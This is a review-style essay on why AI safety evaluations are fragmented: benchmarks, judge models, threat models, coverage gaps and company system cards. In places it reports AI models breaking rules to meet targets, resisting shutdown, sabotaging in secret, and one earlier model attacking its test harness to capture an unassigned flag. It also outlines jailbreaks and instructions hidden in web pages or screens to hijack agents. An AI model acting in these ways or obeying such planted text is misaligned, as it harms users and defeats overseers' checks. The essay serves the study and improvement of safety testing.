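# Fragmented AI safety evaluation and the case for a common standard

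## What a safety evaluation tests

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model or system can cause, assist or permit harm. The companies that build large AI models run these tests before and after release, as do government institutes, universities and a few dozen independent organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review for policymakers, that companies and governments base some major release decisions partly on the results.

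Many of these tests are narrow. A common design sends a model written harmful requests, one at a time, and counts how many it refuses. But models now also read images, draw pictures, hold long conversations and operate other software. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes current testing as fragmented for this reason and calls for standardised evaluations.

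### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which testers reuse to compare models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University likens it to a school exam, because every model gets the same questions and is marked the same way. This makes benchmarks cheap to run and easy to repeat, but it also lets developers train models specifically for the test. A model whose training data included the questions will score higher than it should.

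An adversarial test uses inputs designed to make safeguards fail. Red teaming is the form of adversarial testing in which people or automated attackers search for these inputs, adapting to what the system does. This flexibility makes results vary with who is on the red team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

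Controlled human studies measure people as well as models. In an uplift study, the usual type, one group works on a task with an AI model and another without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a biology study in which one group has the model and the other only web search, and both attempt steps of a laboratory protocol. The gap between the groups indicates how much risk the model adds. People are hard to standardise, though. CSET cites a 2024 RAND study of biological attack planning in which differences in the participants' expertise mattered more than access to a language model. (The models in that study are now several generations old.)

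All of these methods measure proxies, since nobody tests for biological risk by carrying out an attack. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its proxy reflects what the test is meant to measure.

Somebody also has to mark the answers. A large test produces thousands of them, so testers hand much of the marking to a judge model, an AI model that decides whether another model's output is harmful. Judges make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on the responses of four models under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges scored on average only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The sample was hard because another automated judge had already misjudged every response in it or flagged it as harmful, and it left out the plain refusals that make up most responses to an attack.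 The result raises serious doubts about the use of judge models in adversarial tests in particular.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in the 13 judges it examined. The judges were unlikely to change a verdict when given a definition of safety that differed from their built-in one. Testers who write their own definition of harm therefore cannot assume that the judge will apply it.

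A modality is a kind of content that a system takes in or produces: text, images, audio, video, or actions through tools. A tool is outside software that the model can operate, such as a web browser or an e-mail account. A unified multimodal model understands and generates more than one modality.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies who or what causes the harm, with what access and effort, by what route and to what end. The table compares these five parts across three threat models that recur throughout the literature.

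| Part | One harmful request | A skilled attacker who persists | A model that exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A user with no special skill | A user practised at evading safeguards | The model, while working for an ordinary user |
| Access | A chat window | A chat window or a direct programming connection, perhaps through several accounts | Whatever tools and permissions the user has granted |
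| Effort | One message | Days or weeks of attempts, with money and software to help | None from any attacker |
| Route | The user asks and the model answers | The attacker rewords, disguises or splits up the request until something works | The model takes a forbidden shortcut |
| Goal | Harmful content | Harmful content or a harmful action | Completion of the task |

Some researchers define these parts with numbers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines its attacker as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a person who abuses a model through ordinary online access from one who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power or data to retrain it much. It advises against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources.

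The last column of the table needs a different kind of test. *PropensityBench* (2025) treats an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, as the possible source of harm. In this threat model, the agent has access to both safe and harmful tools and, without malice, reasons its way to putting efficiency or success ahead of a safety rule. A benchmark of harmful requests cannot test for this, because the user never makes a harmful request for the model to refuse.

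*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes how to turn a threat model into a test. The evaluator starts with the decision the test should inform, chooses the relevant threat model and risk scenario, identifies the capabilities the AI model would need for the harm to occur, and sets a threshold above which those capabilities count as dangerous. In the paper's example, an official must decide whether to allow a model's deployment, given the risk that software developers without security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. If the attackers were a professional hacking team instead, the official would need a different test, because an expert may gain little from help that would greatly improve a novice's chances.

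### How testers score a model

Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests, once each, and the judge marks 12 of the responses harmful. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a response judged harmful, is 12%. The safe rate, the share of responses judged safe, is 88%.

These two figures mirror each other only when each request gets a single response. Suppose testers try five attacks on each of ten harmful requests, and ten of the 50 responses are harmful. The safe rate is 80%. The worst-case safe rate is the share of requests for which every attack failed, so it depends on how the ten failures are spread across the requests. If one model's failures all came from the same two requests, its worst-case safe rate is also 80%. If another model failed once on every request, its worst-case safe rate is zero. The second model is far weaker against a skilled attacker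 who needs only one success, although both models have the same ordinary safe rate.

Repeated tries quickly raise the chance that an attack succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 1% chance per try becomes about 63% over 100 tries. A judge's errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 100, it has about a 63% chance of reporting a "success" over 100 tries, even if the model never did anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this kind of inflation in an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses to a request.

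A model can also get a perfect safe rate by refusing every request, so the safe rate alone is little guide to whether the model is usable. Testers therefore measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. If it refuses 30 of 200 harmless questions, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, its over-refusal rate is 15%.

The 95% interval shows how far a score might move with a different sample of test items. If testers repeated the sampling many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval runs from roughly 7% to 20% for 12 harmful responses out of 100, and from about 10% to 14% for 120 out of 1,000. A test with 100 items cannot reliably distinguish a model that scores 12% from one that scores 18%.

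Adding test items does not make two safety evaluations comparable if they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents a threat model as three mathematical objects, (*s*, *D*, *C*), where *s* is the true criterion for a successful attack, *D* is the distribution of harmful goals from which requests come, and *C* is the set of conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. Together, these define the probability that an attack succeeds. A published attack success rate only estimates that probability, using a list of requests in place of *D* and a judge in place of *s*.

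Two studies that allow different numbers of tries therefore estimate different quantities. The paper likens this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

### Testing a model and testing a system

Evaluations can also differ in whether they test a model or a system. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, defines a model as the trained neural network and a system as an application that contains it, along with an interface, data connections and safety filters. The same model can be part of many systems that carry different risks.

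Developers place safeguards both in the model and in the system around it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates training measures, which shape the model's behaviour, from measures applied in deployment. A filter may block a harmful request before it reaches the model or a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring may identify an account with a suspicious pattern of use, which the developer can then close.

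Testing a model alone can overstate or understate the risk of the system that uses it. If a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and the system's filter blocks 15 of those answers, the attack success rate is 20% for the model but 5% for the system. If the system also gives the model access to an e-mail account, the model can send messages as well as write them, and a filter that checks only the text on the user's screen may miss what it sends. A test that uses a single message also cannot measure the effect of monitoring that relies on patterns across many messages.

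The Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring a model's dangerous capabilities before developers add safeguards, then testing the safeguards, and retesting them whenever the model gains a new tool or becomes part of a broader system. But wider tests are harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel described the situation as "a mess", saying that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds more sources of variance.

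### One imagined assistant

A hypothetical assistant accepts text, alone or with an image, and can respond with text, a picture or an action taken with a tool. These two kinds of input and three kinds of output make six routes through the system. Each route can lead to harm under any of the three threat models above, which makes 18 combinations. A coverage table shows which combinations testers have tried. The table below is for a benchmark of single harmful text requests, scored on the text that comes back.

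| Input | Output | One harmful request | Skilled attacker who persists | No malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Text | Picture | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Text | Action | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Text and image | Text | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Text and image | Picture | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Text and image | Action | Untested | Untested | Untested |

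The untested cells of the grid include ordinary events. A user photographs a handwritten request that the assistant would have refused if typed. An attacker spends two weeks steering it towards a fake news photograph, one harmless-looking change at a time. A user asks it to tidy a mailbox, and it deletes emails they needed. The grid would grow to 27 combinations if web pages and files that arrive through tools counted as a third kind of input, and the benchmark would still cover one.

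A benchmark that fills one of the 18 cells could cover more than one-eighteenth of the risk if most people use the assistant mainly for text, or if some of the empty cells involve very little harm. Its results could also be a good guide to the other cells if models that do well in that cell also do well in the others.

The first claim in the case against fragmented testing, that narrow tests give inaccurate estimates of real-world risk, is empirical. It gains support if models prevent a harm in one modality or threat model but not in another, if models rank differently in different cells, or if real incidents come from untested cells. It loses support if scores in the tested cell predict scores in the others.

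The second claim is that a common standard would help. Such a standard would be a shared specification, like those standards bodies write, of what testers cover and how they score it. Even if the first claim is true, a standard might not help, because developers might train their models to pass whatever it contained, or specialists might fill the grid between them with separate tests. Conversely, a standard could help even if text benchmarks predicted everything else. One laboratory might allow an attacker one try and another a hundred, and a buyer could not compare their scores. A standard that fixed the number of tries and the judge would remove that obstacle without adding modalities to the test.

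## Reviews of published benchmarks: what they cover and omit

A benchmark need not fill more than one cell of a coverage table if other benchmarks fill the rest. A regulator could then run several and combine the results, provided the published benchmarks together leave few gaps and produce compatible results. Researchers have reviewed the published benchmarks several times, using different samples and asking different questions.

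### How authors build safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They searched a preprint library and the proceedings of machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences for papers that mentioned "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "fairness" or "privacy". After filtering the abstracts by hand, they coded the benchmarks in batches until no new patterns appeared, which happened at 160, and then continued to 210 as a check. One author coded each benchmark and a second reviewed the coding.

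This stopping rule works well for finding out which practices exist but less well for measuring how common they are, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. The sample is also very broad, including tests of gender stereotypes, tests of hacking ability, and even WorldCuisines, a set of questions about food.

The reviewers sorted the benchmarks into four classes, according to whether testers are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

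| Class | Testers' position | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | They watch for the risk and have documented how it arises | Fixed prompts that tend to draw out toxic text | 170 |
| Known unknowns | They expect the risk but do not know what form it will take | Software that searches for new ways past a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Other fields have documented the risk, but safety testers overlook it | A model performs worse on data unlike its training data | 5 |
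| Unknown unknowns | Nobody has foreseen the risk | Several interacting agents begin to behave as a herd | 2 |

Known knowns make up 81% of the sample, partly because a fixed set of items mostly tests for failures that its authors had already thought of, and 89% of the 210 benchmarks use fixed data. Red teams look for unforeseen failures, but much of their work never becomes a benchmark. The boundaries between the classes are also unclear. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, but the coders put AgentDojo among the known unknowns and InjecAgent among the known knowns. The counts are good evidence that benchmarks concentrate on anticipated failures, but weaker evidence that safety testing as a whole does.

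For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only metric is the proportion of passes or failures. With this metric, a model that produces one insult gets the same score as a model that gives one set of working instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks grade the severity of harm, and only 14 of those justify their grades, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

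Only 72 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out. Anyone combining benchmarks for full coverage would have to read the other benchmarks' test items to find their gaps.

Even a careful benchmark can have many of these weaknesses. Yu and colleagues applied their 37-item checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark whose risk categories come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The benchmark fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15. It did well at documenting its categories and comparing them with those of earlier benchmarks, but it used only single-turn prompts and reported refusal rates without confidence intervals.

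*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found related problems in 445 benchmarks. It covers language-model benchmarks in general, including tests of reasoning and programming, and only 8.1% of the articles it reviews (about 36) concern alignment, the category closest to safety.

The review began with 46,114 articles from six major conferences. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked the remaining articles by hand and kept 445. To test the consistency of their coding, they reviewed 46 papers twice. Agreement between the two readings was 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so many of the judgements were debatable.

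Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Sampling was also often weak. In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some did. Such items may differ from the problems the benchmark is supposed to represent. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without calculators, whose questions use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A good score on it would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

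Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the concept had several possible definitions or no clear one. Harmlessness is a typical case among alignment benchmarks, according to the review. The same answer can be scored as harmful on one harmlessness benchmark and harmless on another. The overall percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks alone, though the finding on severity grades suggests that safety testers have similar trouble with definitions.

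### Counts by modality, language, turns and threat model

Neither review shows where its benchmarks fall in a coverage table. Yu and colleagues did not code benchmarks for modality, language or threat model, and Bean and colleagues excluded any benchmark that required audio or video. Other reviews count benchmarks by some of these dimensions, but only one at a time.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest count by language. The review started with 44 open safety datasets, then added 51 that other researchers suggested and 49 found by following references. Of these 144, 113 (78.5%) are in English only, ten are in Chinese only, and 16 combine English with other languages. One of the 16 spans 106 languages, but its test cases were machine-translated from English. The review covers only text datasets by design, so it cannot show how much testing exists for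 images or sound.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) counted evaluations by output modality and area of harm, and reported that evaluations for multimodal AI systems were missing. Several multimodal benchmarks have appeared since.

Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks (68%) rely on isolated, single-turn interactions. The other 67 do not necessarily all test conversations. The coders defined a single-turn test as one question and one answer with no context and no repeated trials, so a benchmark could fall outside the category just by trying each request several times. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) also describes multi-turn tests as scarce, and adds that most of them involve an attacker. Harm that builds up over a long, ordinary conversation gets less attention.

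The review that comes closest to counting benchmarks by threat model covers only agents. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) searched four research databases and the proceedings of major conferences, and found 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave. They classified each by the source of the pressure towards unsafe behaviour.

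| Source of pressure | What the agent faces | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Malicious instructions in web pages, e-mails or tool results | 13 |
| Other agents | Interactions that lead to unsafe behaviour | 9 |
| Structure of the task | Incentives to break a rule, without an attacker | 8 |
| The agent itself | Its own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| User | A request for harmful behaviour | 4 |

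Of the 40 benchmarks, 36 test something other than harmful requests from users, which are the usual subject of text benchmarks but the rarest source of pressure here. This supports the idea that specialized benchmarks fill each other's gaps. But the classification leaves out the attacker's access and effort, which are also part of a threat model, so it would put an attacker with one attempt in the same row as an attacker with a thousand.

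Agent benchmarks have a different gap, which is that most do not closely resemble real use. Thirty-four of the 40 run in sandboxes, which are isolated test environments, and only one uses live systems. Li and colleagues report that agents generally behave unsafely more often in realistic benchmarks than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. If so, this lack of realism makes agents look safer than they are.

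Most benchmarks also test a model through only one access route. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) notes that most evaluations use an API and run each prompt once, whereas many people use a chat window. With web search off, answers from the chat window were less accurate than answers from the API on both benchmarks in the study. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points. These results show that the access route can affect a score, but they measure accuracy, so they don't show that safe rates would change by the same amount.

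None of these reviews counts published safety benchmarks by modality and threat model together, so they do not show how many benchmarks test, for example, a persistent attacker who uses images or an agent that causes harm in response to an innocent spoken request.

### Whether other benchmarks fill the gaps

Papers that introduce a benchmark often compare its coverage with that of earlier ones, which partly shows what the earlier ones cover and omit. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares six earlier safety benchmarks by their coverage of seven tasks for unified multimodal models. Four of the tasks produce images: generating an image from text, editing an image, combining several images, and editing an image over several turns. The other three produce text in response to text, an image, or both.

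Four of the six benchmarks cover one task each: T2ISafety covers text-to-image generation, InpaintGuardBench image editing, CoJ-Bench multi-turn editing, and SALAD-Bench text-to-text. SafeBench covers text-to-text and image-to-text. MM-SafetyBench covers all three tasks with text output.

Each benchmark is narrow, but together they cover every task except image composition, six of the seven. Combining individually harmless images can produce a harmful one, so testing the images separately would not reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues built UniSAFE to cover all seven tasks and tested 15 models on it.

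The researchers chose both the seven tasks and the six benchmarks. Because they were introducing their own benchmark, they had a reason to choose a comparison in which it filled a gap. The choice could also hide gaps. All seven tasks use text and images, so the comparison cannot reveal a shortage of tests for audio, video or tools. A task also counts as covered if a benchmark tests it under any threat model.

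*SafeMT* (2025) makes a similar comparison with seven earlier benchmarks. Three use text conversations, three use single prompts that combine text with an image, and one uses single text prompts. None combines images with conversations, and the SafeMT benchmark fills that gap. The list omits CoJ-Bench, which, according to Lee and colleagues, tests image editing over several turns. The two papers are compatible, because CoJ-Bench scores pictures and the SafeMT benchmark concerns responses to images, but they show how much an apparent gap depends on which benchmarks a paper compares.

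Even text benchmarks have gaps. Yu and colleagues report that when AIR 2024 compared three earlier benchmarks with its categories, the most comprehensive covered 71% of them at one level of detail. The omissions included automated decision-making and discrimination against people with legally protected characteristics. Here too, the paper defined its own categories, though it based them on regulations and company policies that others had written.

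More benchmarks do not necessarily mean broader coverage, because many share material. Of the 59 text datasets from 2024 in the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 reused items from older datasets, and 10 of those contained only reused items. A tester who runs several of them may repeat many of the same questions.

Most of the broad categories, such as images, conversations, agents and hidden instructions, have at least one benchmark. The evidence that fragmentation leaves real gaps is strongest for combinations of conditions, such as several images with one instruction. New benchmarks keep filling these gaps one at a time, and companies may cover others in private tests that a review of published work can't count. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which sorts a selection of safety benchmarks by target, number of turns and environment, still finds that tests of single responses are the most mature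 kind.

### Whether results can be combined

Even if a set of benchmarks filled every cell, a regulator would still need to combine their scores, which often differ in kind. *SafeMT* compares seven earlier benchmarks. Four report an attack success rate, and the others report accuracy, a fine-grained score, or a "degree" of attack success together with a rate of perfect answers.

Even when benchmarks use the same metric, their results are not comparable if they allow different numbers of tries. For example, one benchmark might send each harmful text request once and report an attack success rate of 5%, while another might try each harmful image request ten times and report 40%. The number of tries could explain this whole difference, even if images are no more dangerous than text. Ten independent tries at 5% each would succeed at least once about 40% of the time.

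*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys research on the validity of benchmarks, judge models, adversarial testing, governance and related subjects. Ulurmak and Kurban found 2,734 records, removed 527 duplicates, assessed 389 studies in detail and included 373. They did not try to pool the results into one estimate, which medical reviewers often do with trials, because the studies used incompatible protocols and outcomes.

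A review of public evidence on ten advanced models found no protocol covering several aspects of safety that testers had applied consistently to all ten. Organisations used different threat models, numbers of attempts, judges and ways of reporting. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT standardise part of the work by giving testers shared methods for measuring refusals and resistance to attack. A regulator could use one of these to compare models, but would still lack comparable results for the conditions it omits.

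Combining results would be easier if different benchmarks ranked models in the same order. Li and colleagues tested whether they do by running 12 models on four agent benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and got 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no more than chance would predict (*p* = 0.94).

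Four rankings are too few to rule out weak agreement, and the result has two possible explanations. The first is that the models have different strengths. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when asked, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in what it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet performance targets. A model that is good at refusing harmful requests from users could easily be bad at ignoring a malicious e-mail. The second is that the benchmarks differ in their tools, their scoring and whether they judge a single action, a finished task or a pattern of behaviour.

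If the four results differ because the benchmarks use different threat models, a regulator needs all four and should not average them. If they differ because the benchmarks use different methods, a common method would remove some of the disagreement. Comparing separate benchmarks cannot show which explanation is right, because the threat model and the method change together. Finding out requires a test that varies one condition and holds the others fixed.

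## Developers' documents and research history: why testing is divided

A common method can remove disagreements between safety tests only where testers have no good reason to use different methods. Some divisions in testing come from the risks themselves, and others are left over from how the field grew. Researchers and developers have documented several causes, but we can only make plausible guesses about others.

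### Separate research communities

The best-documented cause is that people from different disciplines test AI for different purposes. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers on AI evaluation, including tests of ordinary performance, and labels each by its goals, methods and research culture. It identifies six paradigms, or groups of studies with similar methods, aims and assumptions.

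| Paradigm | What evaluators want to know | Typical method | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system performs best | A standard set of tasks, often with correct answers | 72 |
| Evals | Whether a system is safe | Red teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities | 13 |
| Construct-oriented | Which underlying abilities explain a system's results | Tasks and statistical models from psychology | 15 |
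| Exploratory | Whether a hypothesis about a system's behaviour is right | Small experiments built for the purpose | 18 |
| Real-world impact | How a system affects the people who use it | Trials with human participants | 4 |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Whether a system stays within guaranteed limits | Methods from software verification | 10 |

A few papers belong to two paradigms. The researchers chose papers for variety, not at random, so the counts are a poor guide to each community's size.

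The communities also use the same words differently. Developers and regulators use a "capability evaluation" to help decide whether a system is safe to release, while a company buying the system uses one to see whether the system can take over a task. Burden and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring a model's capabilities and for identifying its risks.

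In the survey, researchers applied the Evals paradigm almost exclusively to language models, and TEVV mostly to self-driving cars and other systems that act in an environment. Burden and colleagues believe this is because each paradigm arose in response to a particular development in AI, and Evals largely in response to the risks of language models. They add that their focus on recent papers may explain part of the pattern. Sharing methods is also technically difficult, because TEVV can provide formal guarantees only for systems that engineers understand well, which rules out many large models.

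Safety researchers are divided too. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tested its early Gemini models. The paper distinguishes established harms, such as biased output and breaches of privacy, from emerging risks, such as AI help with biological weapons, and notes that different research and policy communities often study the two. Google DeepMind had one council that reviewed work on ethical and safety grounds and another for extreme risks. Yet its staff found that both kinds of testing needed much the same methods, infrastructure and institutions.

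The paper is a company's account of its own work. It is good evidence of how the company organised testing in 2024, but it has no measurements of whether bringing the communities together improved the tests. The separation between communities explains differences in threat models and vocabulary better than it explains the shortage of tests in some modalities, since a biologist and a bias specialist could both work entirely in text.

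### Text first, and mostly English

Many safety tests covered only text because they were written for models that handled only text. Weidinger and colleagues say that models with more modalities need new tests, because harm takes different forms in them. One such test shows a model a photograph of a person and asks how educated that person is. The photograph doesn't contain this information, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Google DeepMind developed better measures of bias across combinations of input and output after reviews of its early multimodal models revealed a need for them.

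Developers still divide their documentation by product line. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of short documents on how the company designed and evaluated each model, has separate entries for Gemini's main language models, its audio models, the Veo video models, the Lyria music models and the models that control robots. Anyone who wants to know how Google tests for one harm in text, speech and video has to piece the answer together from several documents, although separate documents do not prove that separate teams ran the tests.

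Extending a safety test to another language is harder than it looks. Weidinger and colleagues warn that translating English prompts does not always work, because many harms are specific to a culture. A test of hateful language in Hindi needs people who know which insults matter in India. This helps explain why most of the text datasets Röttger and colleagues reviewed were in English only.

Automated classifiers may have reinforced testers' habit of working in English text, though this is conjecture. Google DeepMind's teams used them in place of human raters to keep up with the demand for testing. A team with a reliable classifier for English text can easily mark another thousand English answers, but it would have to build or check a new one before it could mark spoken Hindi.

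### Cost, secrecy and tests that wear out

Every added condition multiplies the work of testing. In its public summaries of model tests, Anthropic (2026) describes giving 61 harmful and 61 permitted coding requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 ten times each, for a total of 1,220 runs. Running the test in five languages would take 6,100 runs, and presenting each request in all five languages as text, as an image and as speech would take 18,300. Somebody would also have to check the translations and mark the results.

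Developers test some models less extensively than others. Anthropic used only automated tests to measure Haiku 5.5's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, without the human experts and participants it uses for some other models. The company's stated reason was that Haiku is not among the most advanced models, not the expense. Weidinger and colleagues report that outside testing can take a lot of time, computing power and engineering support. These demands probably lead developers to skip particular languages or modalities, but this is conjecture.

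Secrecy also keeps testing divided. Google DeepMind distinguishes development evaluations, which engineers run regularly to improve a model, from assurance evaluations, which inform the decision to release it. Assurance evaluations use prompts that the development team cannot see, so that nobody can train the model on them. According to Weidinger and colleagues, publishing tests in full also risks models being trained on them. Another reason to keep a biological test private, which they do not discuss, is that it could teach an attacker something.

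Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safety testing for the company's most capable widely released model. Its main content-safety benchmarks are built from difficult real conversations. OpenAI introduced them because models were scoring close to the maximum on its older tests, and it has dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions for the same reason. It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. One company's testing can therefore be fragmented over time, even if every card covers the same risks.

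### A threshold for each risk

The largest developers have written frameworks for severe risks, with separate thresholds for different dangers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the four domains the framework covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. The framework also includes exploratory work on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind publishes the full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards.

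Anthropic makes a similar division. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Anthropic has other thresholds for autonomy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control in its first sections, then assesses dangerous capabilities in a separate section, following the company's framework.

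These documents show that company frameworks separate tests for severe risks from tests for everyday harmful content. It is less clear whether each risk has its own team. Google DeepMind's two councils divided oversight in roughly this way in 2024, but they may have relied on the same testers.

Outside comparisons tend to adopt the same divisions. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' tests in four domains: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, autonomous AI research, and scheming and misalignment. It found tests in all four for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in three for xAI, and in two for Meta, with few details. It found none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

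The comparison has no rows for modality or language, although one entry shows why they matter. Anthropic and OpenAI used a virology test that combines text with images, while xAI used a text-only version, so their scores come from two different tests with the same name.

The 2026 cards support the main split but not every boundary. The institute counted xAI's test of persuasiveness under scheming and misalignment, but xAI now classes harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, alongside biological weapons and hacking. The institute also reported that Anthropic did no chemical-risk testing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic's current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together. If the same test can fall under different domains in different documents, the boundaries are partly a matter of convention.

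### What recent system cards cover

The table compares OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all released in September or October 2026. The Anthropic column draws on the company's public summaries and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Modalities | Text, text with images, and actions through tools, browsers and computers | Text, and actions through code, tools and a computer screen |
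| Languages | Not specified in the descriptions of content-safety and jailbreak tests | Not specified in the summaries |
| Threat models | Harmful requests; attackers who adapt over a conversation; instructions hidden in outside content; agents that overstep without an attacker | Harmful requests over one or several turns; harmful tasks for agents; instructions hidden in outside content; secret sabotage by the model |
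| Safeguards | Mostly the model without system-level safeguards, with some tests of the protected system | Mostly the model without product safeguards in agent tests; one test used a variant with reduced safety training |

Both companies test all three of the threat models set out earlier. This is much broader than a typical published benchmark.

The gaps are in the combinations. OpenAI has a test of harmful requests that pair text with an image, and another in which an attacker adapts over several turns, but its descriptions do not put the two together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October, keeps vision, jailbreaks and hidden instructions in separate sections. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards.)

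An attacker can target an agent that operates a computer by planting instructions in what appears on the screen. On one benchmark of such agents, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time overall. The rate was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use and 24.4% when the model worked through a graphical interface. The tasks also differed, so the interface may not fully explain the higher rate, but a user who wants the model to operate a computer would learn little from the overall figure.

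The companies mostly report dangerous-capability tests and content-safety tests in separate sections, but the two sometimes overlap. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts includes biological and cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic's content-safety tests include long conversations about biological weapons. Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor in those conversations but worse in ones about surveillance and influence operations. Such tests measure whether a model will help, not how useful its help would be.

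One of OpenAI's tests measures capability and behaviour in the same run. ExploitGym is a set of hacking problems in which a model proves its success by capturing a hidden piece of text, called a flag. For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI put a second, easier flag in the software that runs the test, where the model was not supposed to look. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on that software 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI cautions that a test with two planted targets is limited evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

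Results remain hard to compare even when two companies use similar tests from the same supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on hidden-instruction attacks from Gray Swan, an AI security company, allowing up to 15 attempts per attack. The attack success rate was 8.5% for OpenAI's Astra and 1.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus without its extra protections. That difference should favour Astra, so it cannot explain why Opus scored better, but differences in the attacks or tasks could. Without a shared protocol, the two figures are weak evidence of how much safer one model is than the other.

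### Before and after safeguards

Testing a model before safeguards are added measures what it could do for an attacker who got past all of them, while testing it afterwards measures how well they work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report both results.

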